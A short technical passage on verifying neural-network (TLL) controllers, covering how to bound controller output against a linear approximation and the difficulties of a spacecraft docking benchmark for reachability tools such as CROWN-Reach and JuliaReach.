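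Passing only a range of commands to the plant analysis would also lose how the command depends on the state. The engineer can keep most of this information by choosing a linear function k·x that roughly matches the controller and bounding u(x) − k·x instead of u(x). Subtracting k·x from every local linear function leaves N and M unchanged. The plant analysis then receives the command as k·x plus a small interval, much like the linear bounds that CROWN-Reach uses.

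Docking would be the most natural benchmark for a direct comparison because its plant is linear and has only four states and two commands. Someone would still have to train a TLL controller for it and account for the motion between commands. The safety requirement is also awkward because the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which gives the safe set a curved boundary. In 2026, no tool proved this requirement for the full set of starting states, but JuliaReach proved it after the range of starting velocities was halved.
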